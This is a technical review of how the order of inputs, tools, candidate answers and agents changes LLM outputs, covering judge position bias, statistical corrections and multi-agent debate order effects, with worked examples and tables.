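The largest effects in these studies appear when the answer depends on every item in a long list. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave 15 models up to 2,000 short texts at once. Each model had to sort the texts into two categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and name the more common one. The researchers kept only texts that two test models had classified correctly one at a time, so each text was easy on its own.

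In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues arranged the same 2,000 texts, 1,100 from one category and 900 from the other, in seven ways, for example with the majority category first, last or in the middle, or with all texts shuffled. The gap between the best and worst arrangements was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smallest of any model, and about 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 usually ran out of tokens before answering, so their figures are unreliable.

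These gaps come from only 30 runs for most arrangements. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's average accuracy of 82%, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 19 points if the runs were independent, less than half of the 40 points observed. The direction was also fairly consistent across models, which generally did best when the majority came first. More than half did worst when it was in the middle.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasons before answering but still had a gap of 64 points. Chen and colleagues read 222 chains of reasoning that led to wrong answers, and 72% of them mainly discussed texts from the beginning of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. Telling the model to consider every text, or to count in groups and add up the results, didn't consistently help. Qwen3.6-35B was right in all 18 runs in which it mentioned all 2,000 texts.

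An evaluator who tests only random orders could miss this failure. Suppose a model reads only the first 200 texts and reports the more common category among them. It will always be right if the texts in the majority category come first and always wrong if they come last. In a random shuffle, though, the first 200 texts usually resemble the whole list, so the model will be right about 92% of the time and will look fairly accurate and stable across six random orders.

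Random orders are therefore not enough to test a pipeline that may receive sorted inputs. Customer reviews sorted by rating, for instance, put all the complaints together. The evaluator should also test sorted orders. The pipeline's designer would probably be safer having the model classify small batches and using ordinary software to do the counting. Chen and colleagues suggest this kind of division but did not test it.

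### The order of tools

Prompt order can change an agent's actions as well as its answers. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) studied how models choose between tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking applications to outside tools. They gave five models requests that any of the listed tools could handle, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models called the one listed first in 92% to 100% of trials.

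Other differences between the tools could outweigh their position in the list. Of two tools for placing orders, one took its inputs as separate fields and the other took them as a single object. GPT-5.4 mini called the tool with separate fields in 97% of trials and the first-listed tool in 51%, about what one would expect if position had no effect.

A clear requirement influenced the choice even more. In an email test, only one of two tools could send a copy to another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, models called the first-listed tool in 81% to 100% of trials. When it did, all five models called the capable tool every time, even when it was listed second.

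Paruchuri and colleagues found a similar contrast with two Gemini models. When the right tool was clear from the request, reordering the tool descriptions changed none of the choices on 200 tasks. On a harder set, 52% of one model's choices and 55% of the other's flipped across six orders. These percentages include changes due to chance, but they are far above zero.

*BiasBusters* measures preferences for slots and for tools separately. Slot bias is the share of choices that would have to change for all five slots to be chosen equally often. Across seven older models, it ranged from 17% for Qwen3-235B to 50% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Tool bias, measured the same way, ranged from 25% to 37% and was lowest for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

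Part of this trade-off is arithmetic, because *BiasBusters* rotates the list. A model that always calls the same tool will call it equally often from every slot and so show no slot bias. Low slot bias might therefore mean only that the model strongly prefers one tool, and slot bias could reappear if that tool were removed from the list.

### Why correcting for one slot can backfire

Wang's experiments show that the advantage of being listed first varies, so an evaluator can't measure it once with identical listings and subtract it from every later result. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4-nano. Each gap is the share of trials in which the model called a tool when it was listed first, minus the share in which it called the same tool when it was listed second.

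| The two tool listings | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Identical | +72 |
| Equally capable, without praise | +47 |
| One tool doesn't cover the region or language needed | 0 |
| One tool has praise but too small a numeric limit | −71 |
| One tool has too small a numeric limit; limits in separate fields, no praise | −20 |

Being in the first slot gave a tool a large advantage when nothing else distinguished the tools, had no effect when one tool plainly couldn't do the job, and was a large disadvantage when praise conflicted with a numeric limit. "Praise" here means uncheckable wording such as "world-class". An example of a numeric limit is an email tool that can reach only 3 people when the task requires 120.

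With praise on the weaker tool, GPT-5.4-nano called the capable tool in 49% of trials, about 13% when it came first and 85% when it came second. With identical listings, the first slot received about 86% of the calls, 36 points more than an even split. Correcting for position by subtracting 36 points from the 13% and adding 36 points to the 85% would give impossible rates of −23% and 121%. The average of the two orders, 49%, needs no correction.

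The same model can also prefer different positions in different experiments. In Wang's trials with two neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the first tool only 21% of the time. In Li and colleagues' order-placing trials, it called the first tool every time when the tools differed only in name. The two experiments used different requests and settings, so it isn't clear what caused the reversal, but a position correction based on either experiment would have been badly wrong for the other.

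An evaluator has to vary the order of the actual listings the agent will see. Rotating the tools through all the slots gives a fair average without assuming which slot has the advantage, although each individual choice still depends on the order. For interchangeable tools, *BiasBusters* proposes taking the choice away from the agent. A smaller model first picks the suitable tools, and the software then selects one of them at random. In a test, 99.6% of the tools the smaller model picked were suitable, though it missed 11% of the suitable ones.

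The choice of test tasks matters for the same reason. In the running example, if the legal reviewer reports that a purchase would break the law, the decider will probably reject it regardless of comment order. But if two reviewers are mildly in favor and two mildly against, the order may well decide the outcome. A test set with only clear cases could therefore show no order effect, even in a pipeline whose close decisions depend heavily on order.

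## How much candidate order changes the verdicts of LLM judges

An LLM judge's decisions are usually close, because evaluators often ask it to compare two versions of the same system. What can be reordered depends on the type of judge. A pairwise judge compares two answers, so there are only two orders. A listwise judge ranks three or more answers at once, so a single swap doesn't put every answer in every position. A rubric judge usually scores one answer at a time, but the order of the criteria or possible scores in its prompt can still affect the result.

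### Pairwise judges

Zheng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each of 80 questions and asked three judges to compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that an evaluator could use the order to favor one model. With ChatGPT as the judge, the small model Vicuna-13B could beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions when the order favored it. Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 judges on 22 tasks, in more than 150,000 comparisons. Position bias varied by judge and task and depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers, but hardly on the difference in length.

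Candidate order still affects the verdicts of newer judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested four judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries, which four models had written from 200 news articles. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The researchers held each summary to about a tenth of its article's length because the judges had picked the longer summary in 74% of decided pairs. With length controlled, this fell to 57%. They also tried placing the article before or after the two summaries in the prompt. In every column of the table except the last, the judge had to choose a winner.

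| Judge | Article's place | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Winner changes | Any change, ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 38.6% |
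| GPT-OSS-120B | After | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 30.8% |

The winner changed on 24% to 53% of pairs. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since the two judges that reason before answering can give different verdicts on identical prompts.

The direction of the bias depended on where the article was placed. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favored the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favored the first slot when the article came before the summaries, and the second slot when the article came after them. An evaluator who measured DeepSeek-V3.1's bias in one layout and then moved the article would correct the results in the wrong direction.

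Letting the judge call a tie did not reliably make its verdicts more consistent between orders. It reduced full reversals in seven of the eight settings, but the total share of pairs with any change rose in six, because many verdicts now moved between a winner and a tie. DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie in just one of its 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement between orders rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so merely mentioning the option had changed its choices.

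Other studies also find that judges differ in which position they favor. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares versions of chatbot answers containing advertising, most of the eight judges leaned toward "Version B", Llama-4-Maverick leaned toward "Version A", and GPT-5.4 showed no clear preference. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, found that eight models together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Labels without a natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced this preference by 4 to 7 percentage points, so part of it came from the letter rather than the position.

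### Rubric judges

A rubric typically lists scores from 1 to 5 with a description of each, so scoring resembles answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six judges with ten orders of this list, chosen so that every score appeared in every position equally often. A judge with no position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time. On one set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the last 17% of the time and the first 28%. GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% for both positions.

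The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

These shifts can change which answer wins. When the researchers replaced scores from the usual order of score options with averages over the ten orders, the top-ranked of four answers changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only reflect how the software broke ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the highest-scoring of four answers tied with at least one other in 99% of cases. Averages over several orders contain fractions, so they would separate many answers that had tied before.

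Averaging over different orders also brought scores closer to human ratings, mainly for strongly biased judges. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement seen with ten, and five gave 87%. Running the usual order ten times gave only 8%, so evaluators who can do a few extra runs should use a new order for each.

Telling the judge to ignore order takes less compute but is unreliable. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, such an instruction barely changed the bias, whereas adding worked examples of a low and a high score reduced it by about a third. In one of Padolsey's pairwise tests, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points.

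### A model that separates quality from order

Statisticians have included order in models of paired comparisons since at least the 1970s. The basic version gives each candidate a quality and adds one number, g, for the advantage of coming first:

logit P(i beats j when i comes first) = quality of i − quality of j + g

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). The judge favors the first slot when g is positive and the second when g is negative.

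Suppose a judge picks answer X over answer Y 80% of the time when X comes first and 50% of the time when X comes second (invented figures). The odds are 4 to 1 in the first case and 1 to 1 in the second, and their logarithms are 1.39 and 0. This gives two equations:

- quality difference + g = 1.39
- quality difference − g = 0

Half the sum of the two log-odds is the quality difference, 0.69, and half their difference is the order effect, g, also 0.69. Since 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, X's quality alone gives it odds of 2 to 1. Coming first doubles those odds to 4 to 1, and coming second halves them to 1 to 1. Without the order effect, X would win 66.7% of the time, compared with 65% for the simple average of the two win rates.

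The two figures are close here because g is small, but some judges have a much larger g. *BayesJudge* estimated the bias of three judges that compared news summaries at temperature 0. Converted to g, its estimates are −0.22 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.14 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If two summaries were equally good and the judge named a winner, it would pick the second one about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is compatible with no bias.

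With a g of −4.70, an answer whose quality gives it odds of 2 to 1 would win 1.8% of the time in the first slot and 99.5% in the second. The average is 50.7%, so a clear difference in quality looks like a draw. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this model, averaging the two orders always pulls the result toward 50% but never reverses the winner. An evaluator can therefore use the average to find out which candidate is better, but should use the model to find out by how much.

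An evaluator who tests two candidates in only one order cannot separate quality from order, because there is one equation with two unknowns. With three candidates, the evaluator can separate them even if no pair appears in both orders. If X always comes before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, the three logits add up to 3g, where g is the order effect, because each candidate's quality is added once and subtracted once. Swapping each pair is safer, though, because this method relies entirely on the statistical model being right.

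Cai and colleagues applied the model to 21 judges and more than 410,000 verdicts, covering both orders of answers from three human preference datasets. The estimated order effects varied widely in size and direction. In one test, they kept every comparison in one order but only 5% of the swapped ones. A method that ignored order when pooling the verdicts then became much worse at predicting human preferences, while DIAL remained stable. DIAL also uses a smaller set of human comparisons to adjust the results, because removing the order effect does not make a judge agree with people.

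An important weakness of the model is that it assumes one g for all of a judge's comparisons. Suppose X is clearly better on 30% of tasks and Y on 20%, and the judge recognizes this in either order. On the other 50% the answers are equally good, and the judge always picks the first. X then wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. Fitting the model to these results gives an estimate that coming first multiplies an answer's odds by about 3.1. That estimate isn't accurate for any of the tasks, because order has no effect on half of them and completely determines the verdict on the rest.

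The estimate also depends on the mix of tasks. If only 20% of tasks were close and the rest were still split 3 to 2 in X's favor, the same judge would seem to multiply the odds by only 1.5. An evaluator who estimated g on an easy test set and used it to correct results from a harder one would correct too little.

Real judges' position bias does seem to vary by question. In Yagubyan's small study, GPT-4.1-mini favored the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with no overall bias. Yet 24 of the 29 questions individually showed a significant preference for one slot. The judge must therefore have favored the first slot on some questions and the second on others, and a single g would average out most of this variation.

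Cai and colleagues simulated order effects that differed between pairs of candidates. As the variation grew, the agreement of DIAL's ranking with the true one (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. But the variation was random, so they did not test the more worrying case, where the order effect depends on how close the candidates are. This is a reason to estimate g separately for different kinds of tasks and, if an independent measure of quality is available, for close and clear comparisons.

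### Why close candidates suffer most

Even if g were constant, order would affect close comparisons more than lopsided ones. The table shows how often the better answer wins when a judge doubles the odds of whichever answer comes first.

| Win rate without an order effect | When it comes first | When it comes second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3 points |
| 80% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 22.2 points |
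| 95.2% | 97.6% | 90.9% | 6.7 points |

When one candidate is much better than the other, little else can affect the verdict. A judge may also fall back on position when it has to choose but can't find a difference, which would make g itself larger for close pairs.

Shi and colleagues' finding about the quality gap fits both explanations. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise finds that close pairs account for most of the inconsistency in judges' verdicts, and argues that a well-calibrated judge will often produce this pattern. Even an unbiased judge has to guess when two answers are equally good, so a high flip rate on close pairs doesn't prove that the judge is bad.

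*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* provides only weak evidence against a link between similar quality and flipped verdicts. The pairs on which a judge's verdict flipped were barely more similar in wording and structure than the pairs on which it didn't, but two texts can use similar words and differ in quality, for instance if one gets a number wrong. Nearly all the summaries were also close paraphrases of one another, so there were few clearly different pairs for comparison.

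A judge's position bias distorts verdicts most when the outputs are similar, as they usually are for two versions of one pipeline. Suppose an evaluator creates version 2 of the running example by rewriting one instruction for reviewer C, then has a judge compare the explanations that versions 1 and 2 give for their decisions on 200 requests (invented figures). On 160 requests the explanations are equally good, and the judge picks whichever comes first. On the other 40, version 2's explanation is better 30 times and version 1's is better 10 times, and the judge picks the better one in either order.

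Version 1 wins 170 of the 200 comparisons when it always comes first, and version 2 wins 190 when it does. The order thus changes version 2's win rate from 15% to 95%, although the change to the instruction made a difference on only 40 requests. Over both orders, version 2 wins 55% of comparisons, which is correct but easy to mistake for noise.

### Judging twice and calling disagreements ties

The usual remedy is to run the judge in both orders, accept the verdict if they agree, and otherwise record a tie. Zheng and colleagues suggested this rule in 2023, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives it. In the example above, version 2 would have 30 wins, 10 losses and 160 ties, which is much clearer than a win rate of 55%.

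The rule works well against a fixed preference for one slot, because a judge that always picks the first answer produces only ties and can't favor either system. The remaining verdicts also tend not to contradict one another. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* looked at sets of three summaries for which a judge had named a consistent winner in all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle (a beats b, b beats c and c beats a), compared with the 25% that random verdicts would produce. In the worst settings, however, fewer than a sixth of all sets had consistent winners in all three pairs.

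The individual verdicts that the rule discards say little about which answer is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) ran four judges on pairs with a known better answer. When swapping the answers flipped the verdict, the original verdict had been right only 47% to 51% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. Consistent verdicts were right 60% to 69% of the time, so verdicts that agree in both orders are still often wrong.

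Discarded verdicts can still be informative in bulk. Take the judge that picks X 80% of the time when X comes first and 50% when it comes second. If these rates apply to every task and the two verdicts are independent, 100 pairs will give about 40 wins for X, 10 for Y and 50 ties. The result now depends on what the evaluator does with the ties:

| Treatment of ties | X's share |
|---|---|
| Count each as half a win | 65% |
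| Leave them out | 80% |
| For comparison, the model with an order term | 66.7% |

Counting ties as half a win always gives exactly the average of the win rates in the two orders. Leaving ties out exaggerates X's lead here, because a win counts only if it occurs in both orders, which squares the odds from 2:1 to 4:1. A report that gives a win rate after judging each pair in both orders should therefore include the number of ties and how they were treated.

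The rule is also wasteful with a strongly biased judge. With a g of −4.70 and true odds of 2 to 1, about 978 of 1,000 pairs would end in a tie, so 2,000 verdicts would produce only 22 winners. Choosing a less biased judge would help more than adding tasks. For judges whose internal calculations are accessible, *Will the Judge Flip?* could predict flips from those calculations after running only one order, and did so better than from the judge's visible output, which might reduce the number of verdicts needed.

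A tie may mean that two answers are equally good or that the judge's bias overwhelmed a real difference. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) makes this distinction for another bias, a preference for answers that display citations. A tie is the right result when two answers have the same content, but when they differ moderately in quality, it means that correcting for the bias has made the judge less able to tell answers apart. An evaluator can check for this by adding pairs in which one answer contains a deliberate mistake. If many of those also end in ties, the other ties are not good evidence that two systems are equal.

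Swapping the order of the answers does not remove biases unrelated to position. A judge that prefers longer answers, for example, will prefer them in both orders. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that randomizing the order makes the position effect measurable, but the effects of features of the answers themselves can remain impossible to separate from quality. The verdicts from the two orders can also agree by chance.

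More elaborate judging procedures can reduce disagreement between orders, but largely by producing more ties. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, judges first wrote an analysis of both summaries for each criterion and could then call a tie. Compared with judging each criterion without the analysis or the tie option, this cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. But the judges picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67%. The study had no human ratings to check whether those ties were right.

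Scoring each answer separately avoids candidate order, and Padolsey recommends it for rankings, but it can leave many pairs tied. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separate scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, compared with 3.9% when the judge saw both answers together. Where separate scores tied although one answer was better, direct comparison nearly always named a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. For two similar versions of a pipeline, direct comparison in both orders is therefore usually better, provided the evaluator keeps both verdicts for each pair and not only the combined result.

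## How much the order of agents changes the outcome

When agents work in turn, moving one of them changes what later agents read and write, so comparing two orders measures a total effect that includes these changes. This differs from swapping two answers shown to a judge, which leaves their wording unchanged.

In the running example, swapping the first two reviewers (from ABCD to BACD) can change all four comments, even those of C and D, which stay in slots 3 and 4. Swapping the last two (from ABCD to ABDC) can change only the comments of C and D, because A and B still read what they read before.

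### Speaking first in a debate

Xu and colleagues measured a total effect of this kind in debates between three agents, two running the same weak model and one running a stronger model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the team's answer was the majority choice among their final answers. In one order the strong agent spoke first in every round, and in the other it spoke last. The ten model pairs combined Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash with a weaker model, such as GPT-4o mini. Each pair debated 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks in both orders, at temperature 0.

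To measure influence, the researchers also had each model answer every question alone. They counted only the questions on which the strong and weak models' solo answers differed and the team's final answer matched one of them. These made up about 45% of all questions. The strong agent's influence is the share of them on which the team gave the strong model's answer.

| Benchmark | Influence when first | Influence when last | Team accuracy, strong agent first | Team accuracy, strong agent last |
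|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Mean | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The strong agent had more influence when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Accuracy was also higher with that order in 30 of them, lower in 8 and equal in 2. Xu and colleagues report no same-order control, but chance is unlikely to explain such a one-sided result. Random changes inflate a flip rate because every change counts, but they are as likely to raise the difference between two orders as to lower it.

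Accuracy changed much less than influence, so an evaluator who measured only accuracy would have missed most of the effect. A shift of 21 points on 45% of the questions changed the winning side on a net 9% of all questions. On some of those, both sides were wrong, and on others the weak side was right, so the team's accuracy rose by only 2.3 points.

One debate illustrates how the strong agent loses influence. The question was what determines the dimensions of a key, the metal piece that locks a wheel to a shaft. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. When it spoke after two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that had chosen the thickness of the key, it immediately agreed with them, and all three kept the wrong answer to the end. In a second version, it had instructions to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and resist changing its answer, and it defended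 the shaft diameter and persuaded both weak agents. Across all the model pairs, this instruction raised the influence of a strong agent in the last slot by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points, so yielding to earlier speakers probably explains much of the loss.

The influence gap was wider when the two models were closer in ability. It shrank by about 0.4 points for each extra percentage point of difference between their solo accuracies. The accuracy gap showed no such pattern.

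### What two orders can and cannot show

One strong agent and two identical weak agents can be arranged in only three distinct orders, compared with six for three different agents. Xu and colleagues tested two of them, with the strong agent first and with it last. Moving the strong agent from one end to the other changed the outcome, but because the weak agents stayed together in both orders, the results can't separate a slot effect from a precedence effect.

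Testing the missing order, with the strong agent in the middle, would help show how the number of weak agents speaking before it affects its influence. If its influence stayed near 80%, the drop would require two earlier speakers, perhaps because two matching answers already form a majority. If it fell to about 59%, one earlier speaker would be enough to cause the full drop. A figure near 69% would suggest that each earlier weak agent reduces the strong agent's influence by about 10 points.

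The repeated rounds also narrow down where the effect arises. Writing S for a turn by the strong agent and W for a turn by a weak one, the two debates run as follows:

- Strong agent first: SWWSWWSWWS WW
- Strong agent last: WW SWWSWWSWWS

The ten turns in the long block follow the same pattern in both debates, so the debates differ only in whether two weak turns come at the start or the end. In the second debate, the strong agent speaks last but has less influence than in the first. It therefore loses more by not opening the debate than it gains by closing it.

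### Four agents in all 24 orders

Bajaj and colleagues' credit experiment tests four agents in every possible order: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Within each run, all four use the same model with different instructions. The 5,760 applications cover every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Each agent reads the application and all earlier outputs, then recommends approval or denial, and the last agent's decision is binding.

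The paper gives two sets of ranges for the approval rate, and they disagree.

| Model | Orders tested | Range in the main text | Range in the appendix | Standard deviation across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 67% to above 95% | 36.4% to 95.4% (59 points) | 19.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 14 points | 71.5% to 93.2% (21.7 points) | 6.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | Not given | 71.5% to 93.0% (about 21 points) | 8.4 points |

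The appendix is probably more reliable because it breaks the results down by order, although it also gives a second maximum for the smallest model, 97.8%. Both sets of figures show a large effect. The agents ran at temperature 0.7, and Bajaj and colleagues describe no control that repeated the same order. But with 5,760 applications per order, chance alone would produce an average gap of at most about 2 percentage points between the best and worst of 24 orders. A control would matter much more for estimating how many applicants got a different decision because of the order.

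The ranges that Bajaj and colleagues report shrink with model size, contrary to their claim that ordering effects grow stronger. From the 3B to the 70B Llama model, the range halves in the main text and falls by almost two thirds in the appendix. Qwen's range may be an underestimate, since 16 more orders could only widen it, but its standard deviation is also less than half that of the small model.

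The claim rests partly on a different measure, which is how often agents in a chain agreed. They agreed about 90% of the time with the small model and more than 99.9% of the time with the large ones. High agreement means that later agents reliably follow the first one, but the range across orders also depends on how much the first decisions differ. If a large model's risk manager and data scientist judge most applications alike, changing which one goes first will make little difference, even if later agents copy the first one perfectly. Larger models could therefore defer more to the first agent and still be less sensitive to order. The experiment tested only one small model and two large ones, so it can't establish a general trend in either direction.

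The paper also reports that order effects disappear when the four agents work independently and a judge combines their recommendations. This design stops the agents from influencing one another, but the judge still reads their outputs in some order. The experiment had only one condition with this design per model, so it couldn't have detected an effect of reading order.

### When the last agent also makes the decision

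In the credit experiment, moving an agent to the last slot changes what it reads and also lets it make the final decision. Testing all 24 orders can't separate these two effects, because the last agent makes the final decision in every order.

Suppose the risk manager approves 60% of applications, every other agent approves 90%, and all of them ignore earlier recommendations. The approval rate would be 60% in the six orders that end with the risk manager and 90% in the other 18. A reader could mistake this 30-point range for evidence that the agents influence one another, when it comes only from changing which agent makes the decision.

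The authority to decide does not fully explain the results. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager came first, even though another agent then made the decision. The four roles' approval rates were also much closer together when each worked alone. If the large models' agents agree more than 99.9% of the time, it hardly matters which of them decides. In the small model, authority could still account for a considerable part of the range in approval rates.

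An evaluator can avoid the problem by holding the decision rule constant. Xu and colleagues did this with a majority vote, and the running example does it with a fixed decider. In the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 39.1% of the debate systems covered leave the final decision to a designated agent, such as a judge or moderator. Where the last agent normally decides, an evaluator can record every agent's recommendation and later test a different rule. For example, Bajaj and colleagues' agents all recorded "approve" or "deny". Applying a majority vote to those records, with a rule for ties, would show how much of the range remains when each agent has an equal say, without requiring new runs.

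### Why other debate studies seem to disagree

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found an advantage for later positions. Ten agents first answered each question independently, then each read the others' answers in one prompt and updated its own. Compared with a fixed order, putting the correct answers last raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 41.2% to 64.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 87.2% to 90.4% for GPT-4o mini. In a test on three questions, placing 20 opposing answers after 40 others changed about half of the outcomes. Putting correct answers last requires knowing them in advance, so this ordering can measure the effect of position but can't be used to improve accuracy in practice.

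*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) suggests that debaters seldom change their answers. Groups of two or three agents answered 50 opinion questions independently, then debated them. The agents used GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In their last turn, they still held their original choice in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. When Qian privately told one agent to oppose its partner, the partner changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without that instruction.

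A difference in protocol could explain these results. In the debates and credit decisions where early agents had more influence, only the first agent formed a view before reading anyone else's, so the others had no recorded answer to defend. Zhang et al. and Qian had every agent answer before reading the others' answers, so order could affect only how an agent weighed answers that already existed.

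Two measurements suggest that recording an answer as a model's own affects which answer it prefers. Qian found that Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question and 93.0% once the conversation contained its own answer. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters and found that labeling another agent's message as the model's own earlier response moved its preference between answers 39 to 45 times as much as changing the message's place in the prompt.

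| Study | Did every agent answer before reading others? | What changed place | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No | The strong agent's turn | More influence when first |
| Bajaj and colleagues | No | All four agents' turns | The first role strongly affected approvals |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Finished answers in a prompt | Later answers weighed more |
| Batra and colleagues | Yes | The agent's own answer, before or after the others | Very little effect of position |
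| Qian | Yes | Not tested | Few agents changed their choice |

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because none of the five studies ran the same debate both with and without independent first answers. Adding independent first answers to Xu and colleagues' protocol would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the 21-point gap in influence should shrink.

The studies also measured different things. Qian's percentages include debates in which the agents agreed from the start and had little reason to change, while Xu and colleagues' influence measure covers only disagreements. Opinion questions also have no correct answer that could persuade the agents. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports no significant effect of "debate order", but it uses the term for the order in which agents discussed the characters in a logic puzzle, not the order in which the agents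 spoke.

In a pipeline like the running example, an early advantage and a late one could cancel out. Suppose reviewer A is cautious about security and makes the other reviewers more cautious by commenting first, but the decider gives more weight to the comment it reads last. An evaluator can separate the two effects by saving the comments from each speaking order and showing them to the decider in both reading orders. The table gives invented approval rates.

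| | Decider reads ABCD | Decider reads DCBA |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers comment in the order ABCD | 60% | 50% |
| Reviewers comment in the order DCBA | 70% | 60% |

In normal use, the decider reads the comments in the order the reviewers wrote them, so the evaluator would see 60% under both orders and might conclude that order has no effect. The other two cells show that speaking order and reading order each change the approval rate by 10 points. Filling them in takes fairly little computation because only the decider has to run again, though phrases such as "the points above" need rewording first.

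### How far the results apply to current models

None of these experiments used the strongest models now available. Bajaj and colleagues mostly used models from 2024, as did Zhang and colleagues, and the best model in Xu and colleagues' debates was Gemini 3 Flash. Qian used the more recent GPT-5.6 models but didn't vary speaking order in that experiment.

Within the studies, order often mattered less for more capable models. Putting correct answers last raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on logic puzzles by 22.8 points but did not help the stronger qwen-plus, which already scored 94% and had little room to improve. Stronger models were also somewhat better at resisting the error when most of the team was wrong, though they still usually answered incorrectly. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached the right answer in 3.6% of these cases, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 34.4%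 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably remove the order effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, gained 24.4 points on geometry tasks when the correct answers came last, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained only 2 points.

A smaller effect on influence doesn't guarantee a smaller effect on accuracy. Splitting Xu and colleagues' results by strong model shows the difference:

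| Strong model | Gain in influence from speaking first | Gain in team accuracy | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy when last | Team accuracy when first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7 points | 1.9 points | 52.6% | 61.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.3 points | 2.8 points | 72.0% | 71.2% | 74.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash lost less influence by speaking last, but the loss hurt its teams more, probably because the answers it gave up were more often right. Its teams did better than the model alone when it spoke first, but 0.8 points worse when it spoke last. That shortfall could be chance, but the comparison shows that order can affect whether a debate is worth running.

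An advantage for early speakers is a reasonable hypothesis for a new pipeline in which agents read others' views before forming their own. The size of that advantage is much harder to predict, particularly for teams of equally capable agents, which Xu and colleagues did not test. If the pattern in their mixed teams also holds for equally capable agents, speaking order would shift influence even more in those teams.

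## Testing two orders with split-ballot and paired designs

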